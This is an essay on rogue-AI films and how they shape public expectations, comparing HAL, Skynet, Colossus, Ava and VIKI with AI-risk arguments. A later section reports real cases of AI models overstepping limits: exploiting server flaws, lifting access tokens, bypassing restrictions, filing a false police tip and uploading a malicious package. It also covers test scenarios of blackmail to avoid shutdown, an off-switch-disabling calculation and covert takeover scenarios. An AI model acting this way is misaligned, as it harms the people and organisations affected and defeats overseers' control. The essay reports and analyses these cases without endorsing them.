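# Rogue artificial intelligence in film and its influence on public expectations

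## What counts as a rogue AI film and how common such films are

Rogue artificial intelligence is one of the oldest subjects of science fiction film. In the usual story, people build a thinking machine to work for them, and it turns on them or escapes their control. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is among the best-known examples, and Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* series, has become a byword for the idea. Far more people watch these films than read research on AI, so critics, psychologists and AI developers have asked whether the films affect what the public expects of real machines. The computer scientist Robert Fisher thought they did. In *AI and Cinema* (2002), he called cinematic AI the "key opinion former" on the subject, but he did not offer any measurement of its influence. Measuring that influence first requires deciding which films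 to count.

### Rogue machines, takeovers and their neighbours

A rogue AI is an artificial mind that, for any reason, acts against the people it exists to serve or outside their control. An AI takeover is an outcome in which decisive power over a society or the world passes from people to AI systems. Either can happen without the other. HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew but does not take over a society. In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), an alien visitor explains that his people gave robots permanent power to punish aggression, so the robots hold decisive power without having rebelled.

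A film about a machine that merely breaks down does not count as a rogue AI film. In *Chopping Mall* (1986), for example, an accident sets a shopping centre's security robots on the people inside, but the robots have no minds. This excludes many films. Fisher judged that 46 of the 83 films he accepted as being about true AI contained only mindless machines, most of them efficient killers.

HAL is harder to place, because his story starts with what looks like a fault. He reports that a component is about to fail, but the component turns out to be sound. The two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting him. He then kills one of them, shuts off life support for three sleeping colleagues and refuses to let the last man back on board. Whatever caused the mistaken report, he plans the killings and they serve a purpose, so he counts as a rogue AI even if he is also broken. Many viewers would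 say that he goes mad. Fisher, in *The Robots are Insane* (2002), noticed that nearly all film machines with minds behave abnormally, and suggested that this is because audiences understand insanity more easily than a technical failure. If he is right, screenwriters often present a malfunction as madness, so calling a machine mad does little to establish whether it is rogue or broken.

The robot in *Metropolis* (1927) does not count as a rogue AI because she is the instrument of a human villain, the inventor Rotwang, who built her. Joh Fredersen, the master of the city, has Rotwang give her the face of Maria, a woman the workers trust. The false Maria then incites the workers to wreck the machines that keep their homes from flooding. Fredersen wanted a pretext for using force, but Rotwang wanted revenge on him, and the robot ruins Fredersen by carrying out Rotwang's wishes.

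The escaped replicants of *Blade Runner* (1982) count as rogue because they have left their owners' control, but the word seems unfair because the definition does not consider who is in the right. Replicants are manufactured people who do dangerous work in space. A small group has escaped to Earth, killing as they went, in the hope of living longer than the four years their makers allowed. Nothing in the film suggests that they want to rule anybody. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) describes the replicants as enslaved by humans and hunted by the police. Recent films invite the same sympathy. Big Picture Film Club's *From Villains to Allies* groups Iris, the companion robot of *Companion* (2025), with Ava of *Ex Machina* as characters whom viewers see as abused or captive and want to see escape.

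*The Representation of Artificial Intelligence Characters in Cinema* (2026), which compares four films including *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*, sorts film AIs into tools, agents and person-like entities. The false Maria is best understood as a tool, HAL as an agent and the replicants as persons or something close to it. All of them leave people dead or endangered, and a short plot description may mention little else, which makes it hard to tell the types apart when counting films.

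### From Frankenstein to the films of 2026

The rogue AI story is older than cinema. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to build a mate for his creature because their descendants might threaten the human species. Shelley thus introduced the fear that artificial beings could replace their makers. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which took it from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Instead of a single creature, the play has a manufactured workforce that kills nearly everyone.

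*Metropolis* showed a machine that could pass for a particular person. *2001* replaced the body with a calm voice, a camera lens and control over the air supply. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) added a takeover by a machine doing the job it was given. An American defence computer built to prevent war joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and seizes control of the world to do so. *The Terminator* (1984) made the extermination of humanity the goal, with nuclear war and an army of robots as the means. *The Matrix* (1999) begins after humanity's defeat, among people who do not know about it because they live inside a simulation. *I, Robot* (2004) derived the takeover from safety rules. Its central computer, VIKI, concludes from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which put the protection of human beings first, that she must govern them.

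The newest films portray AI in several different ways. The Entity, in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), is a program that pushes the world towards nuclear war and distorts information, so the heroes can no longer trust what their screens show. In *Companion*, the AI revolts against an abusive owner within a private relationship. In *Mercy* (2026), the AI is a judge and holds its power by law. In *Artificial* (2026), the AI is ChatGPT, a real product that many in the audience will have used.

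### How many films, and how many villains

A list of famous rogue AI films shows how the story developed, but it is a poor guide to how common such films are because it leaves out friendly machines, such as the robots of *Star Wars* and WALL-E.

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, by the data consultant Daniel Parris in Stat Significant, is the largest count. Parris trained a model to classify more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries by whether the film has an AI character and whether that character is a friend or foe of humanity. AI characters, including robots, appear in nearly 15% of this decade's mainstream films. Their share rose substantially in the 1980s and again from the 2010s. The AI is a villain about half the time, a proportion that has stayed roughly constant for seventy years. These figures imply that about 7 or 8% of mainstream films now have a villainous AI.

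Parris remarks that, going by the movies, there is about a 50% chance that AI will seek our annihilation. He offers this as the pessimistic reading, but his data don't support it, because a villain in a plot summary may only want to kill one family or rob a bank. The share of stories with a bad machine also doesn't measure the probability that a real machine will be bad.

The method has other limits. Parris gives no error rate for his model, so readers cannot tell how often it misclassified a cyborg as an AI, or a villain's tool as a villain. Summaries leave out the acting, music and camera work, which strongly affect whether an audience fears a machine or pities it, so the model could easily label the replicants as foes. Giving each film a single label also hides mixed cases such as *Terminator 2*, where a protective machine fights a murderous one. Finally, every film counts equally, whether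 a few thousand people saw it or a hundred million, which matters a lot if the aim is to learn what audiences have absorbed.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as an AI film. Fisher started with 256 films and set aside 36 with cyborgs, whose brains are human, 20 with androids, whose minds he took to be human in all but origin, and 117 that he had not yet classified. That left 83. Replicants are grown rather than assembled, so his rule would probably exclude *Blade Runner*, although most people would name it among the first few AI films they could think of. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) reports that a search for "artificial intelligence" on the film database IMDb returned 735 hits in 2020. The researcher Nadine Hammele, whose book the article describes, then narrowed the field to Western feature films and left out cyborgs and robots from other planets. Peiro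 and colleagues searched the same database for robots and AI and ended up with 113 films. These totals depend at least as much on the selection criteria as on what films exist, so the differences between them are not evidence of a trend.

Peiro and colleagues also collected the synopses of those 113 films, 565 pages in all, and ran them through software that groups passages by the words they share. They named the largest group, with 27% of the classified text, "antagonist" and the next, with 22%, "support". Because these are shares of text rather than of films, a film with a longer synopsis counts for more. The typical words of the antagonist group are "grab", "fire", "door", "shoot" and "gun", and its main films are the *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* and *9*. The support group, which *Star Wars* dominates, is just as warlike. The label "antagonist" therefore goes further than the data support,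 since words typical of a gunfight are weak evidence that a machine has escaped anyone's control.

Some of the clearest takeover films are in neither group. *The Matrix* is in the "rule" group, which has 12% of the text, and *Colossus* and *2001* are in the "institution" group, which has 8%. Using the antagonist share to measure rogue AI would therefore miss HAL, Colossus and the machines of *The Matrix*.

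Another method is to count individual decisions. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) covers 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction and attaches machine-generated tags to the problematic choices that AIs and robots make in them. It includes both the android Ash's attack on Ripley in *Alien* and the heroic robot Optimus Prime's attack on his ally Bumblebee in a *Transformers* film. A count that sorts machines into friends and foes can't record a good machine doing a bad thing. But counting decisions doesn't show how whole stories turn out, including who holds power at the end.

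A content analysis from Istanbul, published in January 2026, examined whether AI films became darker between 2014 and 2024. The researcher found 186 feature films with the IMDb tag "artificial intelligence", between 8 and 24 a year, and selected the film from each year that ranked highest on the site's popularity measure. The researcher then coded these eleven films for eight themes, including support and cooperation, manipulation and threat, and ethics and justice. Up to 2019 the machines are mostly helpers, like the robots TARS and CASE in *Interstellar* or the assistant in Spider-Man's suit, but from 2020 the tone is more anxious.

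The change rests on very few films. One of the six films up to 2019 falls into the critical or anxious group (*Avengers: Age of Ultron*), against three of the five from 2020 onwards. If the four anxious films were spread at random among the eleven, at least three of them would come from 2020 onwards about one time in five. One of the three later films is *Don't Look Up*, a satire about a comet in which the "AI" is the effect of social media algorithms and no machine goes rogue. Five of the eleven are Marvel superhero stories, in which a talking assistant is almost standard. The popularity measure favours mainstream films in English, and IMDb does not disclose how it works. One person did the coding, with a second pass a week later to check consistency. The researcher accepts that the sample is too small to establish a chronological trend. It can show which themes occur in widely noticed films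 and how those films handle them, but not what happened in the other 175 films.

A longer view suggests continuity. Paula Murphy, who examined more than 50 films for a book on the subject, writes in The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* that the technologies that preoccupied filmmakers changed, from video games in the 1980s to the internet in the 1990s, while the fear of AI remained "remarkably consistent". Her reading and Parris's steady half come from different methods, and their agreement is stronger evidence than the shift among eleven titles. That shift could still be real, since villains can become more plausible or more frightening while their proportion holds steady. No one has yet counted the films that fit this definition, in which an artificial mind leaves human control. That count would exclude villains' tools and include justified rebels, so it could be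 higher or lower than the number of villains.

### The machines outside the cinema

Real AI has changed greatly since most of these films came out. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found rapid gains in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Those gains have continued since that February release. In December 2026 the strongest systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, write much of the software at the companies that develop them, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. They are mostly software in data centres, closer in form to HAL than to the Terminator, and none of them holds power over a society. The Safety Report also discusses "loss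 of control", meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Such scenarios may arise if systems become able to evade oversight and execute long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes loss of control as hypothesized and adds that regaining control could be expensive. The Safety Report classifies the danger as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and faulty code, whereas a film critic would put a machine that evades its overseers in a different class from one that makes mistakes. Definitions of loss of control still vary widely, even though California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require developers to assess the risk.

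## Why machines in films turn on people, and how their takeovers unfold

An artificial mind can leave human control for very different reasons, and the reason affects what people could have done about it. Clearer orders might have saved the crew of HAL's ship, but they would not have helped against a machine that hates people. Only some of the machines in rogue AI films are simply evil, although critics of the films often describe them all that way. Well-known films also supply at least five other motives: self-preservation, conflicting orders, an objective pursued without grasping the stakes, rule over people for their own good, and escape from captivity.

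### Six motives

Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation in *The Matrix*, is the clearest case of contempt. He and two other agents capture Morpheus, a rebel leader, and question him to get the access codes for Zion, the last human city. The other two treat this as police work, but Smith tells Morpheus that human beings spread like a virus. He then sends his colleagues out, removes the earpiece that links him to them, and admits that he hates the simulation and its smell. He also wants to leave it, which he expects to be able to do once Zion falls. His hatred doesn't come from the machines he works for, which keep humans alive as a source of power. In the sequels he becomes a threat to those machines too.

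Skynet might have left people alone if they had stopped threatening it, but Smith would not. In *The Terminator*, the soldier Kyle Reese explains only that the defence computers came to see all people as a threat and decided on extermination "in a microsecond". *Terminator 2* (1991) explains what led to that decision. The American military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence on August 4, 1997, and removes human decisions from it. Skynet learns fast and becomes self-aware on August 29. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back and destroy its enemies in the United States. On this account, Skynet turns against people when its operators try to switch it off. Audiences have to trust this account, because Reese repeats what others told him and the fuller version comes from a reprogrammed Terminator. Skynet also hunts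 survivors for three decades, which looks like more than self-defence, although the survivors are trying to destroy it.

Like Skynet, HAL kills after he learns that people mean to switch him off, but something had already gone wrong with him before anyone thought of doing so. A viewer who knows only the film could still reasonably class the two together. HAL asks the astronaut David Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission, brings up the secrecy around it, and, during the same conversation, reports that a component is failing. When the component turns out to be sound and an identical computer on Earth disagrees with him, he blames human error. Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole then shut themselves in a pod to talk in private, unaware that HAL can read their lips. HAL later refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, explaining that he knows about the plan to disconnect him and that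 the mission is too important for him to let Bowman jeopardise it. He pleads that he is afraid while Bowman removes his memory modules. A recorded briefing then plays, and Bowman learns that HAL alone had known what the mission was for.

*2001: A Space Odyssey* establishes that HAL was keeping a secret, but not that the secret made him kill. That explanation comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which Clarke and the director Stanley Kubrick developed alongside the film and which came out after it in 1968. In the novel, HAL cannot reconcile his general duty to relay information accurately with his orders to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. He reasons that with the crew dead, he would have nobody to lie to. Unlike in the film, the order to disconnect him comes from Earth, and he kills the sleeping crew members by letting the ship's air out into space. In Clarke's sequel, *2010: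 Odyssey Two* (1982), and its 1984 film adaptation, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, finds that the contradiction drove HAL to paranoia. In the film adaptation, the White House is to blame for the orders. Chandra eventually tells HAL the truth about the danger he is in, and HAL accepts his own destruction so that the humans can escape.

People who say HAL killed because of contradictory orders are relying on the books and the sequel. The 1968 film allows that explanation, but it equally allows that HAL fears death or puts the mission above the crew.

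The military computer in *WarGames* (1983) has a clear objective but does not understand what it refers to, so consistent orders would not have prevented the crisis. David Lightman, a teenager, dials into the computer, which controls America's nuclear missiles, thinking it belongs to a games company. He starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, playing the Soviet side, and the simulated attack appears on the air defence command's screens as a real one. Lightman hangs up, but the computer keeps playing and calls him back. When he asks whether this is a game or real, it asks him what the difference is. It needs the launch codes to win, so it locks its operators out and starts working through the possible combinations. The operators dare not cut the power, because the missile silos would interpret a shutdown as the destruction of the command centre and launch. Lightman and the computer's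 designer, Stephen Falken, finally get it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games always end in a draw. It then runs through its war plans, finds no winner in any of them and gives up.

The machine learns that nuclear war is unwinnable, not that it is terrible. If one of the plans had produced a clear American victory, the machine would have had a reason to launch.

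The computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* already understands that real people will die. The President gives Colossus control of the country's missiles and seals it inside a mountain where nobody can tamper with it. Colossus detects its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles to get it back. Engineers later try to disarm the remaining missiles in secret, but Colossus notices and blows up missile sites in both countries. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Overview — Colossus* (2019) transcribes its subsequent broadcast to the world, in which Colossus reasons that it was built to prevent war, that man is his own worst enemy, and so "I will restrain man". It admits to killing thousands to establish control, and justifies this by the millions who would have died later. Finally, it tries to persuade its creator, Charles Forbin,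 that they can live in peace. According to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, the condition is that the computer stays in control, and Forbin answers "Never".

Colossus is frightening partly because its argument makes some sense. Someone who accepts killing a few people to save many more can reject it only by saying that the forecast is wrong, or that nobody gave a computer the right to make that choice. VIKI, in *I, Robot*, makes a similar case for governing people to protect them.

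Unlike Colossus, which seeks power over people, Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, wants to escape their control. Nathan, the head of a technology company, keeps her in locked rooms under cameras and invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to judge whether she has a mind. Ava causes power cuts so that she can talk to Caleb unobserved, and she warns him not to trust Nathan. Caleb learns that Nathan will wipe her memory to make way for the next model, and he finds a recording of an earlier robot smashing its own arms against a door. Nathan then reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape, but Caleb has already reprogrammed the locks. Ava and another robot, Kyoko, kill Nathan. Ava covers her mechanical body with skin from older models, leaves Caleb shut inside and boards the helicopter that has come to collect him. The film ends with her among crowds in a city, where she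 had told Caleb she would like to be.

Ava's captivity does not easily excuse her leaving Caleb behind, because he had helped her. She might see him as a danger, since he knows what she is, or she might not care what happens to him. The film doesn't settle this, and how viewers interpret it probably determines whether they see Ava as an escaped prisoner or a villain.

### Power as a means to something else

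Many AI safety researchers think that a dangerous system would need none of these motives at the start, and that an ordinary task could be enough. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument, which rests on instrumental goals, meaning things an agent seeks because they help it reach some other goal. Whatever its task, a capable system may try to stay on and acquire resources, because it cannot finish its work if people switch it off and can usually do it better with more money, computing power or influence. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world because people might switch it off and are using resources that could become paperclips.

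A small calculation shows how a system could resist being switched off without being designed to. Suppose it scores 1 if it completes its task and 0 if it doesn't. Left running, it succeeds 90% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. Its expected score is 0.63 (0.7 × 0.9) if it leaves the switch alone and 0.9 if it disables it. A system that picks the action with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though it earns no points for staying on. Designers can reverse this result by subtracting more than 0.27 for tampering with the switch, provided the system cannot avoid the penalty. The system must also be able to plan ahead and have information about the switch for the problem to arise.

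Film machines tend to become dangerous when they become self-aware, as Skynet does, but in this argument the machine doesn't have to be conscious. It only needs an accurate picture of its own situation, just as a chess program can protect its king without fearing for it. The machine doesn't need to dislike anyone either. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger to that of an engineer on a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants.

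Steven Pinker, a psychologist, objects that the human drive for dominance came from natural selection, which machines have not undergone. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, sees no reason why anyone would build a robot with a drive for self-preservation. These are good objections to Skynet, which appears to value survival for its own sake. They are weaker against the paperclip machine, because nobody gave it such a drive. Pinker's other objection is stronger. He expects a culture of engineering safety to stop researchers from accidentally releasing a malign system, and the calculation does leave open how often developers would get the scoring wrong or fail to notice the mistake. Omohundro is less confident, and argues that engineers do not design today's automated systems for this kind of safety.

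The six films can be compared with the researchers' account by separating each machine's goal from what it seeks along the way.

| Machine | What it is trying to achieve | What it seeks as a means | Does the motive depend on hatred or consciousness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Smith | To be rid of humans and leave the simulation | Zion's access codes | Yes, hatred |
| Skynet | To survive; the films give no further aim | The death of anyone who could switch it off | Not hatred; the story begins with self-awareness |
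| HAL | To complete the mission, by his own account | His own continued operation and the crew's deaths | Neither, if the mission is his real reason |
| The *WarGames* computer | To win the game | Launch codes | Neither |
| Colossus | To prevent war | Control of the missiles, and obedience | Neither |
| Ava | To get out | Caleb's trust | Not hatred; her consciousness matters to the story |

Colossus, the computer in a 1970 film, fits almost exactly. Its makers give it a goal that anyone would endorse, and it takes power because power helps it achieve that goal. The *WarGames* computer fits more narrowly, since it seeks launch codes for the sake of a game. HAL fits if viewers believe what he tells Bowman about the mission. Skynet comes closer than its reputation suggests, because its first strike is a calculated response to an attempt to switch it off. Ava uses her charm as a means to an end,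 though she may value freedom for its own sake. Only Smith clearly does not fit, and the machines that employ him fit better.

The claim that films show only evil machines is therefore false. These six films illustrate different motives, but they don't show how common each one is, and no one has counted motives across a large sample. A machine can also be calculating in the plot but look hateful on screen. Skynet's soldiers have metal skulls and glowing red eyes, which viewers may well remember better than two sentences about a shutdown attempt.

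The films differ more consistently from the researchers' account in how much attention the machines pay to people. Smith despises people, Colossus wants to improve them, and Ava studies one of them closely. Hawking's comparison instead likens people to ants and the AI to an engineer whose attention is on the dam. The *WarGames* computer comes closest to that indifference, but even it repeatedly telephones its opponent.

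### What Claude did on live websites

AI developers now publish cases in which their own models went beyond what people had allowed, so machines in films can be compared with real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude, its family of AI models, during tests and use by staff. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal.

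Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning that Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* recounts several of the cases. One model, Claude Mythos Preview, hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file requested, and used it to copy files, including the script's own code. It found a flaw there that let it run commands, and then completed the calculation. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, was trying to get records from a local government's property map. It took working access tokens from a settings file that the map sends to every visitor's browser and queried the server directly.

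Claude's behavior in these cases resembles that of the *WarGames* computer more than that of any other film machine. Both look for access because a task requires it, and neither is hostile. Many of the cases also began with unclear or impossible tasks, which is loosely similar to HAL's trouble in the novel, although Claude tried another route, whereas HAL killed the crew. The differences are large. In these cases Claude used its access to finish the task and did not build up lasting power, and nobody has reported that it resisted being switched off. Film machines also need motives, whereas Claude may simply have acquired a habit. Training probably rewarded some of this persistence, since Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that encourage its models to get around restrictions.

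Some of the cases were mistakes. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or it had accidentally closed the copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but continued because it predicted there would be one more confirmation page. Calling either model a rogue AI would be an exaggeration.

The false murder tip is the case that sounds most like a film. On July 18, Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form as someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* calls this the first known instance of "a rogue AI" apparently trying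 to pass a bogus tip to the authorities. But Haiku's instructions did not forbid submitting forms, and Anthropic, going by the transcript, thinks it was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. This is a developer's reading of its own model, and Anthropic has said it may change. The police marked the tip as spam but still objected to a machine presenting invented evidence as a witness's memory. A detective who believed the tip would have wasted time, whatever Haiku's reasons were.

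More serious incidents came to light earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for much of the world's Python software. Anthropic found that Claude was repeatedly reckless in the narrow pursuit of a task and tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real. The cases uncomfortably resemble *WarGames*, in which people also set up what they believed was a game and the machine kept playing it against the real world. Unlike the *WarGames* computer,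 which could not tell the difference, Claude had evidence that it discounted.

A real counterpart to Ava's escape would be a model that breaks out of its sandbox, the walled-off computing environment in which developers test it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent tests found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox to reach off-limits outside resources, though models did use gaps that people had left by misconfiguring it. In the summer of 2026, however, agents in an OpenAI test got onto the internet and spent days breaking into another company's servers. Neither finding suggests that a model wanted freedom.

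The best evidence for self-preservation comes from invented situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from the previous year in which models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. That is close to what Skynet and HAL do, on a smaller scale. When Anthropic published the tests, it had seen no such behaviour in real use, but Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test. But Haiku 4.5 also submitted the false police tip, so a perfect score on one known test doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic traces the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. If so,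 stories about rogue machines may have influenced the machines as well as the public, though internet text also includes a lot of nonfiction argument about AI risk.

### The standard takeover and the unnoticed one

Film takeovers often follow a standard course. A single, named machine suddenly becomes self-aware and makes open war on humanity, then a small group of people finds its one weak point and wins. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet starts a nuclear war 25 days after it enters service. The human resistance destroys its defence grid in 2029, and the heroes try to prevent the war by destroying a computer chip and a mechanical arm that Skynet's future makers depend on. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, the weak point is the Entity's original source code, which lies in a sunken submarine.

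Several of the best-known films depart from this course at some point. *Colossus* ends with the computer in charge. *The Matrix* starts long after the war. *WarGames* has no war, and its heroes win by teaching the computer that nuclear war cannot be won. *Terminator 3* (2003) reads almost like a reply to the earlier films in its series. The military puts Skynet in charge of removing a virus that is spreading through the world's computers, without realising that the virus is Skynet. The heroes set out to destroy Skynet's central core but discover that it has none, because it is running on computers all over the world, and they cannot stop the missiles from launching.

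Researchers' scenarios differ from the standard film plot. In one kind, the takeover is fast but hidden. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it a misconception that an AI would need robots to take over. A sufficiently intelligent system with internet access could scatter copies of itself, obtain money through cyberattacks or blackmail, and persuade large numbers of people to do what it wanted. Such a system would have good reason to avoid open war until it was sure of winning, and by then there might be little fighting. Films are right that a takeover could be quick. The sudden awakening is less plausible, and so are the decades of fighting that follow, in which a machine capable of seizing the world keeps sending armed humanoid robots after people.

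The other kind of takeover is gradual and may not involve a rebellion. Companies, armies and governments hand over one decision after another because the machines do the work better or more cheaply. Each step looks sensible, but eventually people can't take the decisions back, because they have lost the skills or because any country that did so would fall behind its rivals. There may be thousands of systems from competing developers, with none of them in charge, and there may be no specific date on which control passed from people to machines.

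Films do show this process, usually in the background. *WarGames* opens with a drill in which too many missile officers fail to turn their keys, and officials respond by giving the job to a computer. In *Terminator 2*, the military first fits its stealth bombers with computers from the company that makes Skynet. They fly perfectly without crews, so Congress funds the larger system, and only then are human decisions removed from strategic defence. The Terminator explains all of this during a car journey, so the most realistic part of the story takes up about a minute of a film that runs for more than two hours.

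The real incidents of 2026 suggest why AI misbehaviour is so hard to film. A film's audience finds out what the machine is doing because it announces itself, as Colossus does to the whole world, but nobody knew about the real incidents until somebody searched the files. Anthropic learned of the Philadelphia tip on September 28, 72 days after Haiku submitted it. An early scan of about 141,000 test transcripts, the written records of what a model did, missed one of the four cybersecurity incidents. The company then searched some 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. In later experiments at Anthropic, the harmful acts were things like altering records, hiding a change to some code and mislabelling a transcript.

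A feature film needs an opponent the audience can recognise, and a voice or a body is easier to recognise than a million lines of records. The story has to come to a head within about two hours, which favours a sudden awakening and a countdown. The heroes' choices have to matter, which favours a machine with a single core or chip that a handful of people could attack. Robots with guns give the camera something to follow. The humans usually win, but more because of commercial habit than because the story needs it. *Colossus* does without a human victory, though it keeps the central machine, the announcement and the man who defies the machine. A film about gradual loss of control would lack most of these elements. Its characters would have no moment at which they could still have pulled the plug, and no reason at any particular moment to want to.

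## VIKI in I, Robot and her case for ruling people to protect them

In *I, Robot* (2004), people spend years giving the central computer, VIKI, more to look after, until she protects a whole city and can reprogram the robots in its homes. Then she uses that access to seize control in one night. She says she is following the safety rules people gave her, and she reasons better than most film villains, so her argument is worth checking step by step.

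### How VIKI takes over

The film is set in Chicago in 2035. VIKI, short for Virtual Interactive Kinetic Intelligence, runs the headquarters of U.S. Robotics, the dominant robot manufacturer. Alfred Lanning, the company's chief scientist, built her. She also designed the city's protective systems, and she tells detective Del Spooner that she has cut traffic deaths by 9% that year. The company is about to launch a household robot called the NS-5. According to the studio's *I, Robot Retail Pressbook* (2004), there will be one robot for every five people after the launch. Each NS-5 has a permanent link to headquarters for software updates, and VIKI controls the link.

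Just before the launch, Lanning falls to his death from his office window. The police assume suicide, but Spooner, who distrusts robots, suspects one of them. In Lanning's laboratory he finds Sonny, an NS-5 that Lanning built specially. Sonny has no link to headquarters and can choose whether to obey his rules. Spooner later comes to suspect Lawrence Robertson, the head of the company. This false trail is effective enough that the reviewer for Mind Matters (2024), who had seen the film several times, still forgot that Robertson wasn't the main villain. Robots attack Spooner repeatedly, but nobody believes him because everyone believes that robots cannot harm people.

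The NS-5s then destroy the older robots, impose a curfew and overwhelm the police. Spooner gets into the headquarters with Sonny and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin. They find Robertson strangled, and Spooner realises that VIKI has been directing the NS-5s through their link. Lanning had foreseen her plan, but she watched him too closely for him to warn anyone. He therefore had Sonny promise to kill him, expecting Spooner to investigate, and left recorded messages as clues. In one of them, he tells Spooner that the Three Laws of Robotics can logically lead only to revolution.

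Sonny pretends to side with VIKI, then turns against her and helps Spooner reach her brain. Spooner injects it with nanites, microscopic machines that destroy it, and the NS-5s immediately go back to normal. *I, Robot* (2004), a review from August 2004, concludes from the plot that people should beware of robots whose manufacturer can constantly change their behaviour by download. These remote updates are probably the most realistic part of the plot. Manufacturers now update cars and phones in the same way, and whoever controls the updates can reach every device at once.

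The building is VIKI's only body. In the *I, Robot Retail Pressbook*, production designer Patrick Tatopoulos compares her brain to a heart, and the strips of light along the corridors and rooms represent her veins. When she speaks to people, shards of light form a woman's face, translucent and almost expressionless, and keep shifting while she talks. The actress Fiona Hogan gives her a calm, even voice. VIKI is polite but condescending. She greets Spooner by his rank, asks people to "please understand", and explains herself at length to people she could have killed, but she also tells them that they are like children. When Spooner is about to destroy her, she tells him that he is making a mistake rather than begging as HAL does.

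VIKI was a late addition to the story. Screenwriter Jeff Vintar's original script had a smiley-faced machine named Hector, according to Bullard and Weiss in *I, Robot Didn’t Actually Start Off as an Isaac Asimov Adaptation*. Vintar replaced Hector with VIKI because the studio wanted the change, and he says it still breaks his heart. Critics have since treated her being female as significant.

### The Three Laws and what VIKI makes of them

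Isaac Asimov first set out all three laws in his story "Runaround" (1942). In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

When Calvin accuses VIKI of violating these laws, she denies it. "As I have evolved, so has my understanding of the Three Laws," she replies, in a speech that Robo Culture Wiki's *I, Robot* transcribes. She goes on to list wars, a poisoned Earth and ever more inventive means of self-destruction. Her argument, with the unspoken parts filled in, has three premises and a conclusion:

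1. The First Law forbids robots to let people come to harm through inaction.
2. People who are free to run their own affairs harm themselves through war and pollution, and will eventually destroy themselves.
3. Control by robots would prevent more harm than it would cause.
4. Robots must therefore take control, because leaving people free would break the First Law.

The inaction clause in the first premise does come from the First Law, and it is very demanding. Human law mostly forbids people to hurt each other and only sometimes requires them to help. A robot under the First Law has to step in whenever it could prevent harm, and people are always at risk of some harm. Asimov knew that deleting the clause would not solve the problem. In his story "Little Lost Robot", some robots have a First Law that contains only the ban on injuring people. Calvin points out that such a robot could drop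 a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to catch it.

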